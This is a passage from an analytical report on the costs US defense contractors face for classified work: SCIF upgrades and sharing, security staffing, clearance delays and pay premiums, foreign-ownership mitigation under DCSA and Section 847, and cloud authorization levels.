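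For now, what an existing SCIF must change depends on its sponsor, its contracts and the date of its next accreditation. Cushman & Wakefield expects a revised standard that will also apply to rooms already in use, but gives no date for it. A contractor that rebuilds now might have to redo part of the work, while waiting might mean joining a long line for builders and specialists. The firm recommends going ahead, but as a real estate broker it may benefit from that advice. Waiting seems more sensible for a company whose accreditation has years to run and whose sponsor has not asked for shielding.

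Many contractors rent their premises, so who pays for SCIF upgrades depends partly on the lease. A tenant may need the landlord's consent before opening up the walls, and may have to restore the space when the lease ends. Staff can't work in the SCIF during the renovation, so the company may also have to pay for a temporary one. Stolley and colleagues advise tenants to agree in advance who is responsible for upgrades, and to seek a lease they can end if the building can't support them.

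The time left on the lease can matter as much as the construction price. In the example above, shielding adds $6.4 million to the cost of the large SCIF. If the lease has four years left, that comes to $1.6 million a year, or twice the rent. Retrofitting a finished room might cost more, because the builders first have to strip it. The landlord could share the expense in return for a longer lease or higher rent, particularly if other contractors nearby would want the space later.

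### Sharing and renting

In principle, standards issued in 2010 solved much of this problem by letting a contractor that works for two intelligence agencies use one SCIF for both. Any SCIF that one agency accredited "shall be reciprocally accepted" by the others, as the Federation of American Scientists' *ODNI Issues New Security Standards for Intel Facilities* (2010) reported. The main exception is for rooms with waivers.

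In practice, an agency must ask permission before using a SCIF that another agency accredited. Spangler and Adler object that agencies act as if they own rooms that contractors built. They estimate that reciprocity could save hundreds of millions of dollars across the defense industry, but do not show a calculation. MITRE found that uneven reciprocity was forcing companies to maintain redundant facilities.

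Sharing between companies is even harder. Subcontractors told MITRE they had waited months to get into a prime contractor's SCIF, even with the right clearances. Some primes are short of space, but others refuse for business reasons. The government seldom requires primes to plan for subcontractors' access. A prime also gains little by letting in a possible competitor, and it has to supervise the visitors and answer for their mistakes.

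MITRE wants the Pentagon to keep a registry of accredited rooms, require prime contractors to submit access plans, and let them recover the cost of hosting subcontractors. The last proposal may matter most, because a registry would show subcontractors where the rooms are but wouldn't give the owners a reason to share them.

The security rules allow companies to share a SCIF, within limits. A company can divide a SCIF into compartmented areas so that people without access to a program don't see its material. If an area stores tightly controlled material, everyone with free access to the area must be briefed on everything inside. Two companies could easily take turns using a meeting room, but sharing a room full of papers and computers that neither could put away would be much harder.

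For occasional work, the specification has a much cheaper option that needs no special construction. An agency can accredit a temporary secure working area for up to 12 months. Staff may handle SCI there for less than 40 hours a month but can't store it, and the room must meet the sound standard if they discuss it. A company with eight hours of SCI work a week would fit within the limit, though it would still need an accredited place to keep the material.

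The Pentagon also launched the Secure Space Network in September 2026, which is to build about 50 mobile SCIFs and send them to military bases and industry sites, according to *Pentagon kicks off pursuit of mobile SCIFs to aid defense companies* (Harper, 2026). That is about one for every 250 US cleared facilities. The mobile SCIFs could help a company through the months before its own room is ready, but there will be far too few to replace permanent space.

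Commercial landlords can also rent out accredited space. The tenant still needs a sponsor, and the landlord will charge for the months when the room is empty. Renting or sharing makes most sense for a company with little SCI work or an uncertain contract. If four such companies split the $145,000 yearly cost of the small SCIF, each would pay about $36,000, plus the cost of scheduling and supervision. A team that works with SCI all day would save little, because it would fill the room by itself.

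## Cleared staff and the security office that supervises them

A company needs cleared staff to use an accredited room. By mid-2026, the government was continuously monitoring about 984,000 contractor employees who hold clearances, according to ClearanceJobs. Their employers train them, pass on their reports and watch for signs of trouble. Companies budget for this work under the security office. For a growing company, the months that new hires spend waiting for clearances can cost more than that office.

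### What the security office does

Under the NISPOM, a cleared company's senior manager, FSO and insider threat official share a long list of recurring tasks.

| Duty | What the company has to do |
|---|---|
| Training | Brief employees before they first see classified information and at least once a year afterward, with separate insider threat training |
| Reporting | Tell the government about employees' foreign travel and contacts, suspicious approaches, and behavior that casts doubt on someone's reliability, such as unexplained wealth |
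| Document control | Mark, store, track and destroy classified material; return the government's material after the contract, though the company can usually keep copies for two years |
| Computer systems | Get DCSA's authorization for each classified system before using it, then monitor it |
| Visits and subcontracts | Check visitors' clearances and need to know; pass the rules on to subcontractors |
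| Self-inspection | Inspect the whole program at least once a year; the senior manager certifies the result |
| DCSA reviews | Prepare records, make staff available and fix what the inspectors find |

A non-possessing company can skip most of the document and computer work, but the training and reporting remain.

Some of these tasks take far longer than they sound. One contractor said in March 2026 that it had spent over a year trying to get the government account code it needed to buy a new safe, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026), the record of a committee where agencies and contractors discuss the program. Other tasks are getting quicker. DCSA said at the same meeting that it authorizes a classified computer system in 64 days on average, against a limit of 90. Industry representatives have also designed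 a one-hour insider threat course that DCSA accepts instead of its own five-hour course. If one person at each of 12,500 facilities took the shorter course, companies would save 50,000 hours.

### What the official burden estimates count

The Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the rule that turned the manual into a regulation, estimates only what the new requirements would cost industry. The biggest new requirement was that 543,462 employees with Secret clearances had to start reporting their foreign travel.

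| New task | Assumed time | Cost to industry |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the rule | 10 hours per FSO in the first year, falling to 2 | $9.9 million in the first year, falling to $2.0 million |
| Checking existing contracts for extra costs | 9 hours per small company, 240 per large one | $55.0 million, once |
| Training Secret-cleared staff to report travel | 1 hour per FSO in the first year, then half an hour | $1.0 million, then $0.5 million a year |
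| Reporting foreign trips | Half an hour for each of 483,681 trips | $16.8 million a year |

The department used federal pay rates and doubled them to cover benefits and overhead. That works out to about $70 an hour for the FSO of a small company and $99 for the FSO of a large one.

The department estimates a net cost of $10.5 million a year, after subtracting $11.8 million in annual savings at 20 companies with owners in allied countries. Those companies no longer have to wait for a special decision on access to the most sensitive information. The rest of industry gets none of those savings, so its cost is closer to $22 million a year.

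Even that figure is unreliable, because it omits some staff time. The training estimate counts the FSO's hour but not the time of the employees being trained. If all 543,462 of them attended for an hour, their time would cost about $38 million. The travel estimate omits the time the FSO spends collecting the reports, briefing some travelers and entering the trips in a government database. If that work took fifteen minutes per trip, it would add about $11 million a year.

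On the other hand, the department probably assumed far too many trips. It divided the number of travel requests in a Pentagon travel database by the number of travelers and got about 0.9 trips per person. That calculation included only people who had traveled, so applying the result to all Secret-cleared contractor employees assumes that nearly all of them go abroad every year.

The estimate also excludes existing paperwork, such as security agreements, foreign-interest questionnaires and clearance records. The Pentagon gets separate approval for those forms, and the new rule did not change them.

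### How many security staff companies need

The 2020 rule also gives average security costs by type of facility, which ISOO's reports did not. The averages come from the last industry survey, in 2017. ISOO then suspended the survey until someone designs a better method.

The table converts each average into full-time staff at the department's own hourly rates, as if the facility spent all the money on people.

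| Facility approved to store classified material | Average yearly cost, 2017 | Equivalent full-time staff |
|---|---|---|
| Small business | $133,612 | 0.9 |
| Larger business, leaving out the largest sites | $432,312 | 2.1 |
| Largest sites | $4.8 million | 23 |

The averages are consistent with each other only if there are about 130 "largest sites", so the 21 facilities in DCSA's top class may each cost well over $4.8 million. Headcounts could also be higher than the table suggests, since guards earn less than an FSO.

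The average small business can't be paying for a full-time FSO as well as alarms and computers, so the FSO presumably often has another job, which the rules allow. MITRE wants to add the manager of classified computer security to the list of required officials, and says this person could also work part-time or split the week between several companies.

MITRE defends the expense by comparing the manager's salary, $119,000 to $164,000, with the average cost of a data breach, $4.4 million. But the company pays the salary every year and has no breach in most years. On those numbers, the manager would have to cut the yearly chance of a breach by about three or four percentage points to cover the salary.

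The best clue to the ratio of security staff to cleared workers is in the committee minutes, where an industry representative mentions 26,000 industry users of the government's personnel vetting systems, or one for every 38 monitored employees. Most users are presumably security staff, though many will be part-time, and the count leaves out guards and others who don't use those systems.

Small programs cost more per cleared employee. In a sample of about 1,000 facilities, the Department of Defense found an average of 28 cleared employees at small businesses and 179 at larger ones. Suppose a startup has five cleared employees and an FSO who spends a quarter of the week on security. At $70 an hour, the FSO's time costs about $36,000 a year, or $7,200 per cleared employee. Two full-time officers at a site with 179 cleared employees would cost about $2,300 per cleared employee.

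### How long a clearance takes

An employee can't apply for a clearance alone. The company must already have its facility clearance, or be in the process of getting one, and the FSO has to confirm that the person needs access. Only US citizens qualify, apart from rare limited authorizations, and separate export rules govern what foreign staff may see. The process then has three stages:

1. **Initiation.** The employee fills in a long questionnaire about past addresses, jobs, finances, foreign contacts and conduct. The FSO reviews it and sends it to DCSA with fingerprints.
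2. **Investigation.** DCSA checks records and, particularly for Top Secret, interviews people who know the applicant. The government pays for this.
3. **Adjudication.** DCSA officials weigh the results and decide whether the person is eligible.

About 98 percent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favorably, according to the director of the Pentagon office that hears contractors' appeals. That office also reviews the government's case before DCSA can deny or revoke a contractor's clearance. Over the past year it rejected 90 of 1,024 of those cases as factually or legally inaccurate.

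For April to June 2026, ClearanceJobs reports an average of 243 days for a contractor's first Top Secret clearance and 197 days for Secret. Much shorter figures also circulate. The lowest are in the *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* from the Performance Accountability Council, the interagency body in charge of vetting reform, and cover only the investigation. For the whole process, the council's *TW 2.0 Quarterly Progress Review (FY26-Q2)* gives government-wide averages, and ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) gives DCSA's averages for contractors.

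| What the figure measures | Period | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigation only, cases handled by DCSA, fastest 90% | January–March 2026 | 44 days | 57 days |
| Whole process, government-wide, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 92 days | 205 days |
| Whole process, contractors, fastest 90% | October–December 2025 | 156 days | 227 days |
| Whole process, contractors, all cases | April–June 2026 | 197 days | 243 days |

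In late 2025, contractors waited 70 percent longer for a Secret clearance than the government-wide average. ClearanceJobs' *A Simple Data Change Could Transform the Security Clearance Process* (2026) attributes much of the difference to military recruits, whom the services clear in such large numbers that they pull the average down. A company should therefore base its plans on the contractor figures.

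Between the last two rows, DCSA switched from measuring the fastest 90 percent of cases to measuring all of them, so the 41-day difference for Secret doesn't show that waits grew by that much. The new measure is more useful to a company, because some of its applicants may be in the slowest tenth.

Adjudication now takes longer than investigation. Top Secret cases take 97 days to investigate and 126 to adjudicate, and Secret cases take 59 and 117. DCSA said in March that cases had piled up at adjudication because it had completed so many old investigations. Hiring more investigators would do little to reduce that backlog.

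Even the contractor figures exclude the time an applicant spends filling in the questionnaire, because DCSA counts from the day it receives the form. Clearance statistics in general may also be unreliable. When GAO checked the timeliness data that agencies send to ODNI, 86 percent was inaccurate, a third of it by 20 percent or more. Much of what the government told Congress and the public between 2020 and 2024 made the process look faster than it was.

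### What the wait costs

If benefits and office costs add 40 percent to salary, an engineer with a salary of $150,000 costs the company $210,000 a year, or $575 per calendar day. The table shows the cost of the wait at the latest average times.

| While waiting, the engineer | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| has nothing useful to do | $113,000 | $140,000 |
| spends half the time on useful unclassified work | $57,000 | $70,000 |
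| has nothing useful to do, but gets an interim clearance after 45 days | $26,000 | $26,000 |

The middle row is probably most realistic for a company with some commercial business. A firm that does only classified work may be closer to the top row. Ten engineers waiting half-idle for Secret clearances would cost about $570,000, more than four times what the average small business with classified storage spent on its entire security program in 2017.

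An interim clearance lets the person start classified work while the investigation continues. DCSA grants it if early checks turn up nothing worrying. The 45-day figure is a guess, because the government publishes no average for contractors, according to *DCSA Processing Times*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers. Not every new hire gets an interim clearance. If seven in ten did and the rest waited idle for the full 197 days, the average cost for a Secret clearance would be about $52,000.

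Companies should not plan around the government-wide figures for preliminary decisions, which let people begin a job but are legally separate from a contractor's interim clearance. Agencies take about 23 days to make a preliminary decision on a high-risk position and eight on a moderate-risk one, and about 80 percent of people in vetting can start work before the final decision, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report*. Only about half of agencies submitted data. An interim clearance also rarely gets anyone into SCI or a special access program.

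A company can avoid paying for idle time by making a job offer and submitting the candidate for a clearance before the start date. The candidate stays in the old job while waiting, and after eight months may well decide not to leave it. Large contractors can move people between projects while they wait. A startup with one classified contract doesn't have the spare work to do this, and is unlikely to hold on to a good candidate for that long.

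### After the clearance arrives

The government used to reinvestigate clearance holders every five years or so. It has largely replaced this with continuous vetting, in which automated checks of criminal, financial and other records produce an alert when something new turns up. DCSA can now learn of an arrest within days.

But the work of resolving alerts is falling behind. The number of cases that needed further investigation rose from 9,000 to 27,000 in the spring quarter of 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council. The employee can often keep working in the meantime, but an open alert can block a move to a new contract or special access program. For the employer, this is another clearance delay, which the official processing times don't include.

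Contractors asked DCSA in September how long alerts take to resolve. *Contractors Seek DCSA Metrics on Continuous Vetting* (Jamison, 2026) reports that the agency is gathering more information. The Department of Homeland Security, which handles its own alerts, has published averages ranging from about 15 days in one component to 71 in another. Contractors also want DCSA to involve the FSO sooner. DCSA sometimes contacts the employee directly, although the FSO is more likely to know whether that person still works for the contractor and which contract is waiting.

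### Moving a clearance between agencies

In principle, a clearance is valid across the government. Agencies must accept each other's investigations and decisions at the same or a higher level, with limited exceptions. Within the Pentagon, DCSA takes about two days to accept an existing clearance.

Contractors, however, told MITRE that some transfers took days but others took months or more than a year, even when the employee had a current clearance and no new problems. Agencies added their own checks, and intelligence agencies often required another polygraph. Sometimes the same person doing nearly the same work could start at once under one type of contract but had to wait months under another.

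Both accounts may be accurate. The two-day figure measures how quickly DCSA recognizes a clearance inside one department. Contractors care when the employee can start, which may also depend on a second agency's rules, a polygraph and a separate judgment about fitness for the job. MITRE's interviews can't show how common the long waits are, and GAO found in 2024 that the government had no reliable data on how often agencies honor each other's decisions. In 2026, GAO was still recommending better computer systems for these transfers to ODNI.

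MITRE recommends a single framework for all agencies, with common polygraph standards and written reasons for any extra check. Some extra checks may be justified, because a spy agency has more to lose from a bad clearance decision than an office that buys trucks. Requiring written reasons would at least separate those checks from ones that agencies run out of habit.

### Slots for compartmented programs

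A cleared employee who needs access to SCI or a special access program may also have to wait for a slot, because the Pentagon caps the number of contractor staff it will admit. The limits on special access programs apply mainly to technical staff on a particular contract. Contractors complained about the shortage of SCI slots for senior leaders and for the contracts, HR, IT and finance staff who support the projects.

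The caps hurt small companies most. A prime contractor tends to fill the slots with its own people first, and a small subcontractor may have no other project for an engineer who is left out. Many contractors told MITRE that they work around the caps by reading people in and out of programs, sometimes every week.

This swapping seems to defeat the purpose of a cap. If two employees take turns in one slot, two people know the secret, and the security office has twice the paperwork. MITRE suggests letting companies justify how many slots they need and giving them temporary extras at busy times. That would probably give more people access on any given day, but it might not increase the number who have ever had it. ODNI said in March 2026 that a new policy on clearances for support staff was awaiting final signature.

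An employee who has a slot must still be briefed. A July 2023 Pentagon memo allows government security officers to delegate the briefing to the contractor's own security staff, but contractors told MITRE that many officers refuse.

The cost of these delays is very uncertain. MITRE's illustrative 100,000 lost hours a year would be worth about $10 million at $100 an hour. But a Pentagon official told the advisory committee that an Air Force pilot program had cut processing times by 60 to 80 percent and recovered about $100 million a year in billable time. A single military department would then have recovered ten times MITRE's figure. The program may have sped up the whole approval process, not just the wait for a briefing, or one of the numbers may be badly wrong. The minutes include no calculation for the $100 million.

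### What a clearance adds to pay

An engineer who already has a clearance can spare an employer most of this waiting, and can therefore ask for more money. A fair measure of the difference compares two people with the same skills and job in the same city, only one of whom has a clearance. Average salaries are a poor measure because many cleared jobs are in engineering or computing, and many are in the Washington area, where all salaries are high.

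The cost of waiting for a clearance gives a rough idea of what the clearance alone might be worth. In the example above, hiring an engineer who is already cleared saves between $26,000 and $140,000. If the engineer stays four years, the company could pay an extra $6,500 to $35,000 a year and break even. That is 4 to 23 percent of the $150,000 salary, and the low end applies to jobs where an interim clearance is enough.

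The real premium could be higher, because the company may also lose revenue or the contract itself after a late start. Part of the premium compensates staff for the drawbacks of cleared work, such as reporting vacations, taking polygraphs and leaving phones outside the room. MITRE heard that some cleared professionals move to ordinary jobs to escape the downtime and uncertainty. Slow transfers tend to lower the premium, because a clearance that the next agency takes a year to accept is worth little to an employer that needs someone soon.

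A company can't avoid the pay premium by getting its own people cleared. Once they have clearances, competitors will pay extra for them, so the company has to match the offers or wait for a replacement to be cleared. For 100 engineers earning $150,000 each, a 10 percent premium would cost $1.5 million a year, more than three times what a typical larger site spent on its whole security program in 2017.

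## Foreign investors and the price of shielding a company from them

A company with cleared staff and a secure room can still fail to qualify for classified work because of its foreign investors. The measures that DCSA requires to contain foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) can change who sits on the board, how staff email their colleagues abroad, and which services the company may buy from its parent. An expert told MITRE that about 3 percent of some 10,000 cleared entities, or roughly 300, operate under such measures.

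### What Standard Form 328 asks

Every applicant for a facility clearance must answer questions on Standard Form 328 about foreign shareholders, directors, contracts, debts and income. The supporting papers listed in a Federal Register notice include charters, board minutes, stock records, loan agreements and income statements. DCSA released the current version of the form in May 2025, with nine questions and six pages of instructions, according to Crowell & Moring's *New SF-328 Released And Embedded Guidance Seeks More Information Up Front* (2025).

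A company owned entirely by Americans can still have a FOCI problem, for example if it has foreign debt or earns much of its revenue from a foreign contract (Holland & Knight, 2024). DCSA looks at how much power each foreign party has over the company, particularly whether that party can appoint a director or control the business outright.

Companies told MITRE that the new form takes between 3 and 300 hours to complete, with an average of 138. The time depends mostly on how many questions they answer "yes". The Department of Defense estimates that the form takes 100 minutes. At the $66.23 an hour that the department uses for a related task, 138 hours costs about $9,100, and 100 minutes costs $110.

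Each figure may be reasonable for a different kind of company. MITRE's FOCI findings come from 21 respondents, 11 of them companies already under mitigation and the rest mostly lawyers and consultants who specialize in the subject. Their average is probably much too high for a machine shop owned by one American family. The Pentagon's average of 100 minutes covers 62,950 companies, most of which presumably have little to disclose. That figure is hard to believe for a startup with several venture capital funds among its owners. The startup may not know who invested in those funds, and the funds may refuse to tell it. One company listed every shareholder with at least 1 percent, and DCSA still asked for more.

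Final approval takes 40 weeks on average after submission. Three interviewees reported waits of about two years, and said DCSA had not asked them for more information until a year had passed. By the time DCSA finishes, the company may have raised money or changed suppliers, in which case it has to revise the form. It may also struggle to tell which changes it must report, because DCSA cancelled its guidance on "material" changes in 2021 and had not replaced it when MITRE published its report.

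### What the owner gives up

If DCSA finds FOCI, it chooses a measure that fits the foreign party's power. The table runs from the mildest to the most severe.

| Measure | Usual trigger | What the foreign owner gives up | What the company adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Too few votes to elect a director | Any access to classified information | A formal commitment by the board to keep the owner away from it |
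| Security control agreement | A minority owner with a right to a board seat | Part of its influence on the board | At least one outside director, a security committee and control plans |
| Special security agreement | Majority ownership or effective control | The ability to outvote the outside directors | More outside directors than the owner has representatives, plus the committee and plans |
| Proxy agreement | Majority ownership or effective control | Nearly all its voting rights | Cleared US citizens who vote the shares |
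| Voting trust | Majority ownership or effective control | Its voting rights and legal title to the shares | Cleared US citizens who hold and vote the shares |

A board resolution costs little. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* gives the example of a British citizen who owns 10 percent of the voting stock but can't appoint a director. A stronger version, the special board resolution, is for minority owners who lack control but have some influence over operations. It is the most common measure, according to ISI's *Special Board Resolutions and QMPs*, a guide from a firm that sells compliance services to contractors. Most of the about 300 mitigated companies may therefore pay far less than the budget below.

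The cost rises sharply once a foreign owner has a board seat. Under a security control agreement, outside directors balance the owner's representatives on the board. Under a special security agreement, outside directors must outnumber them, according to 2023 slides published by NDIA, a defense industry association. Outside directors must be US citizens with clearances and no other ties to the company or its owner, and DCSA must approve them. They attend quarterly meetings of the board and of its government security committee, which oversees compliance and also includes the company's cleared managers.

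The company then has to write several plans and follow them:

- An electronic communications plan sets out how it will separate its networks from the parent's and monitor email and calls between them.
- An affiliated operations plan lists every service that the company shares with the parent or its other subsidiaries, such as payroll, legal advice or sales, and the safeguards for each. Companies told MITRE that it typically takes six months to finish.
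- A technology control plan says how the company will keep foreign directors, staff and visitors away from protected technology.

Proxy agreements and voting trusts restrict the foreign owner further. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) put them in a separate class, under which the owner "relinquishes most ownership rights" to US citizens whom the government has approved and cleared. The owner still receives the profits but has almost no say in how the company is run.

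However, the harsher measure can be better for the company's business. A special security agreement limits access to the most sensitive categories of information, including Top Secret and SCI. Unless the company's owners are in certain allied countries, the government may have to decide that giving it this information serves the national interest. Proxy agreements and voting trusts have no such limit. A foreign parent that mainly wants a financial return from Top Secret contracts might choose to give up its votes, but one that bought the company to combine the two firms' technology would lose most of its reason for the purchase by doing so.

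### A budget for a special security agreement

MITRE calls outside directors and security committees expensive but gives no prices. The official burden estimates cover the cost of filling in forms, and the Pentagon's latest rulemaking on foreign ownership explicitly excludes the cost of mitigation. Any budget must therefore rest mostly on assumptions.

The example below is a company with 300 employees, $75 million in yearly revenue and a foreign parent that owns all the shares. The parent has two representatives on the board, so the company needs three outside directors.

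| Yearly item | Assumption | Cost | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside directors' fees | 3 at $75,000 | $225,000 | Estimate |
| Directors' insurance and travel | $15,000 each | $45,000 | Estimate |
| Compliance manager | 1 full-time, $141,500 plus 40 percent for benefits and office costs | $198,000 | Salary from the middle of MITRE's range for a classified computer security manager; the rest is an estimate |
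| Outside lawyers | 150 hours at $700 | $105,000 | Estimate |
| Separate email, network and monitoring | $600 per employee | $180,000 | Estimate |
| Services no longer shared with the parent | 2 extra staff at $150,000 | $300,000 | Estimate |
| One full update of Standard Form 328 | 138 hours at $66.23 | $9,000 | MITRE's hours, Pentagon's hourly rate |
| Setting up the agreement and splitting the networks | $500,000 over five years | $100,000 | Estimate |
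| **Total** | | **$1.16 million** | |

That is about 1.5 percent of revenue and more than twice what a typical larger site spent on its whole security program in 2017. If DCSA let the company keep using the parent's finance and HR departments, the total would fall to about $860,000. If directors' fees were twice as high and the company needed a second compliance manager, the total would be closer to $1.6 million.

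Small companies pay much more per employee, because they need nearly the same board. The directors, the compliance manager and the lawyers cost $573,000 in this example, or $1,900 per employee. At a startup with 30 employees, the same people would cost about $19,000 per employee. The startup could save money by making the compliance manager part-time, but it would still need nearly as many outside directors.

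Some of the network expense may also be duplicated. Most of the mitigated companies told MITRE that their electronic communications plans repeat cybersecurity controls they already document for CMMC. They want DCSA to accept a CMMC certificate for the overlap and to review only the monitoring of messages to and from the parent. That seems like an easy saving, provided the certificate covers the same network as the plan.

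### Waiting for permission

The budget leaves out lost business, which could easily cost more than the directors. Suppose a company expects $10 million a year from a classified contract, at a 10 percent profit margin. If DCSA's 40-week review delays the start and the customer doesn't extend the end date, the company loses about $770,000 in profit.

Companies can sometimes begin under interim measures, but these are often stricter than the final agreement. One company couldn't talk to its parent to obtain commercial technology, which delayed a military product by more than a year. Intelligence agencies had approved another company, and customers in the Pentagon wanted to give it classified contracts, but DCSA had repeatedly turned down its application, taking about a year each time. The company instead got clearances for about 25 employees through its intelligence customers, and most of those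 employees had to take polygraphs that the Pentagon wouldn't have required.

Delays continue after the mitigation agreement is in place. Companies may need DCSA's approval to link to the parent's website, hold a joint marketing event or change an employee named in a shared-services plan. Approvals took between one and ten months. One company waited 19 months for an updated proxy agreement with mostly administrative changes.

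MITRE wants outside directors and security committees to approve routine matters themselves and notify DCSA afterward. The case is strong for decisions about marketing events, because the directors already have clearances and legal duties under the agreement, and the company pays them to exercise judgment. It is weaker for decisions about shared computer systems, where a mistake could expose data before DCSA reads the notice.

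Mitigated companies also say that contracting officials and prime contractors avoid them. On some bid forms, a company must state whether it is foreign-owned but has no space to add that DCSA has approved its safeguards. The companies believe they earn better security ratings than their competitors, which would make avoiding them unfair as well as costly. MITRE did not check the ratings and recommends that DCSA do so.

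### Section 847 and the $5 million line

Until now, ownership review has mostly applied to companies with classified work. Section 847 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 extends it to many unclassified contracts. The Pentagon published a proposed rule to carry this out in May 2026, in the Federal Register (2026). For contracts and subcontracts above $5 million, companies would have to:

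1. file Standard Form 328 with DCSA and identify their beneficial owners, meaning the people or firms that ultimately control the shares;
2. obtain an "eligible" status in DCSA's online system before the Pentagon awards, modifies or extends the contract;
3. put any required mitigation in place within 90 days;
4. make sure that subcontractors above the threshold are eligible too.

Commercial products and services are exempt unless a senior official decides that the contract poses a security risk. The Pentagon had not named the official when it published the proposal.

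Many defense contracts let the government place orders over several years without promising a total, so it isn't always clear when a contract reaches the $5 million threshold. Suppose a company receives five orders of $1.5 million each. No single order reaches the threshold, but if the orders are counted together, the fourth brings the total to $6 million, and the company needs a review in the middle of the work. MITRE set out several possible readings, some of which also count unexercised options.

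The proposed rule mentions individual orders above $5 million, which suggests counting them separately, but it doesn't settle how to treat the overall agreement. CODSIA (2026), a council of eight industry associations, wants the Pentagon to state that only the value of a single contract or subcontract counts. That would be easier to administer, though an agency could then avoid reviews by splitting its orders. Some of MITRE's interviewees would prefer a test based on both value and how sensitive the technology is, since a $4 million contract for missile software may deserve more scrutiny than a $20 million contract for building repairs.

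The Pentagon estimates that the rule could affect 37,740 companies, 57 percent of them small businesses. It started with the 3,774 companies that win awards above $5 million in an average year, assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each winner, and multiplied the three numbers. But those assumptions imply only 7,548 bidders and 18,870 subcontractors, or 26,418 companies in total. The real number could be lower still, because many subcontractors work for several prime contractors and many have subcontracts below the threshold.

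The official cost estimate is less reliable than the count of companies. The Pentagon puts the yearly burden of Standard Form 328 at $7.4 million, and assumes that a bidder needs ten minutes to verify that its information is current. CODSIA objects that the estimate leaves out legal review, tracing owners, and mitigation. If 3 percent of the 37,740 companies needed mitigation, the same share as among cleared companies, that would be about 1,130 companies. If one in ten of those needed measures as expensive as the special security agreement above, they would spend about $131 million a year. The one-in-ten share is a guess, and DCSA may accept lighter measures for unclassified work, but a small number of cases that expensive would cost more than all the forms.

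As of July 2026, these requirements did not yet bind contractors. A Pentagon instruction from May 2024 sets out how the department's staff should carry out the reviews, but companies take on the duties only when a final rule puts the clause into their contracts. That rule was originally due in 2021, according to King & Spalding's *The FOCI Requirements Are Coming to Unclassified Defense Contracts*. The comment period closed on July 6, 2026, and DCSA expected a final version by October 1, according to ISI's *FOCI Expansion Rule* (2026).

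### Can DCSA review 40,000 companies?

The government justifies the rule by arguing that an adversary can do damage without classified access. A foreign investor in an uncleared supplier might use its stake to obtain designs or other sensitive data, and the Pentagon often doesn't know who owns the supplier. The proposal says adversaries have already exploited this gap, but it gives no examples and doesn't estimate how much theft the reviews would prevent.

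Industry mostly accepts the argument. MITRE's interviewees, with and without foreign owners, recognized the risk and the need for reviews, and MITRE concluded that the government should make the requirements faster and more flexible without reducing them. CODSIA also supports the aim of Section 847, and the dispute is about what happens to a contract while DCSA is reviewing the form.

According to ISI, DCSA's yearly FOCI caseload would rise from about 2,000 to more than 40,000. The agency would have 25 working days for each review, compared with the 40-week average that MITRE found for the existing process. The comparison is a little unfair to DCSA, because the 40 weeks include corrections and final approval, and most of the new companies will probably have no foreign owners. Crowell & Moring's *Proposed DFARS Rule Could Require Disclosures and Mitigation Related to Foreign Ownership* (2026)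 reports that DCSA says it is ready and can avoid delaying awards.

DCSA's record gives reason to doubt that it can handle the new work. It is already behind on its inspections, and GAO found its computer system inadequate. Even if all 479 people in its industrial security mission did nothing but ownership reviews, each would have more than 80 a year. Cleared companies fear that the new work will slow their own cases. They also object to a second review of ownership that DCSA has already examined, and MITRE recommends letting them attest that nothing has changed instead.

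CODSIA proposes a pilot and a gradual start. It also wants the Pentagon to let awards and extensions proceed when a company has filed on time and DCSA has found no risk that can't be mitigated. This would protect companies from a backlog they didn't cause, but complicated foreign ownership takes longest to review, so the exception would tend to help the companies that most need scrutiny. The exception is easier to defend for extensions than for new awards, because a company already doing the work has the information, and stopping its contract for a few weeks won't get it back.

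## Classified cloud regions and accredited computing

Even after a company's owners, staff and rooms have passed review, it must get its computers approved before putting government data on them, or rent from a cloud provider whose service the government has already examined. For Secret and Top Secret work, the provider must run separate data centers, called regions, that have no connection to the public internet.

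### How a cloud service gets approved

Civilian agencies use the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), which the General Services Administration (GSA) runs. Its purpose is to have each cloud service examined once, so that every agency can reuse the results. GAO's *Cloud Security* describes the traditional route:

1. The company finds an agency to sponsor it and writes a plan describing its security measures.
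2. An independent assessor, whom the company pays, tests the service and reports the weaknesses.
3. The company sets out how and when it will fix them.
4. The sponsoring agency decides whether to accept the remaining risk, and FedRAMP then checks the file and lists the service for others.

FedRAMP sorted services into low, moderate and high levels by how much harm a breach could do. In April 2023, about 76 percent of agencies' authorizations were for moderate services. A FedRAMP listing has never required other agencies to accept a service's risk, though FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026* says that far too many people inside and outside government thought it did.

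The Pentagon adds its own requirements and grades services by impact level. The table draws on guides from three compliance sites: Compass IT Compliance's *Understanding DoD Impact Levels for Cloud Security*, Continuum GRC's *FedRAMP and DoD Impact Levels* and TrustAtlas' *DoD Impact Levels (IL4 / IL5 / IL6)*.

| Impact level | What the service may hold | What the provider needs |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public or non-critical information | FedRAMP Moderate |
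| 4 | CUI | FedRAMP Moderate plus Pentagon requirements |
| 5 | More sensitive CUI and unclassified national security systems | FedRAMP High plus Pentagon requirements; facilities on US territory under US citizens' control |
| 6 | Classified information up to Secret | Infrastructure isolated on the Pentagon's Secret network; cleared staff |

Level 1 would have covered public data that needs no protection, and the Pentagon merged Level 3 into Level 4. Officials also speak of Level 7, a semi-official term that generally refers to Top Secret networks (Breaking Defense, 2026).

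The Defense Information Systems Agency grants cloud providers a provisional authorization at each level. Military customers can reuse it, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, but they still have to get their own systems approved. Building on an authorized cloud can save a software company a lot of work, because the provider has already handled the buildings, the hardware and much of the network.

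### What authorization costs the company

The best figures come from GAO, but they are limited. GAO asked 13 providers what they had spent on FedRAMP between 2020 and 2022, and eight gave estimates. These ranged from $300,000 to $3.7 million and averaged about $1.55 million, for a total of $12.4 million.

Those eight all included the outside assessor, but four left out their own labor and contractors. One company's $367,000 covered only the assessor, while a small business that also counted labor and infrastructure changes reported $3 million. The higher figures are therefore probably closer to the full cost. In earlier interviews reported by FedScoop, the median cost for four providers was $2.25 million. All four owned their infrastructure, so a company that rents its servers might pay less.

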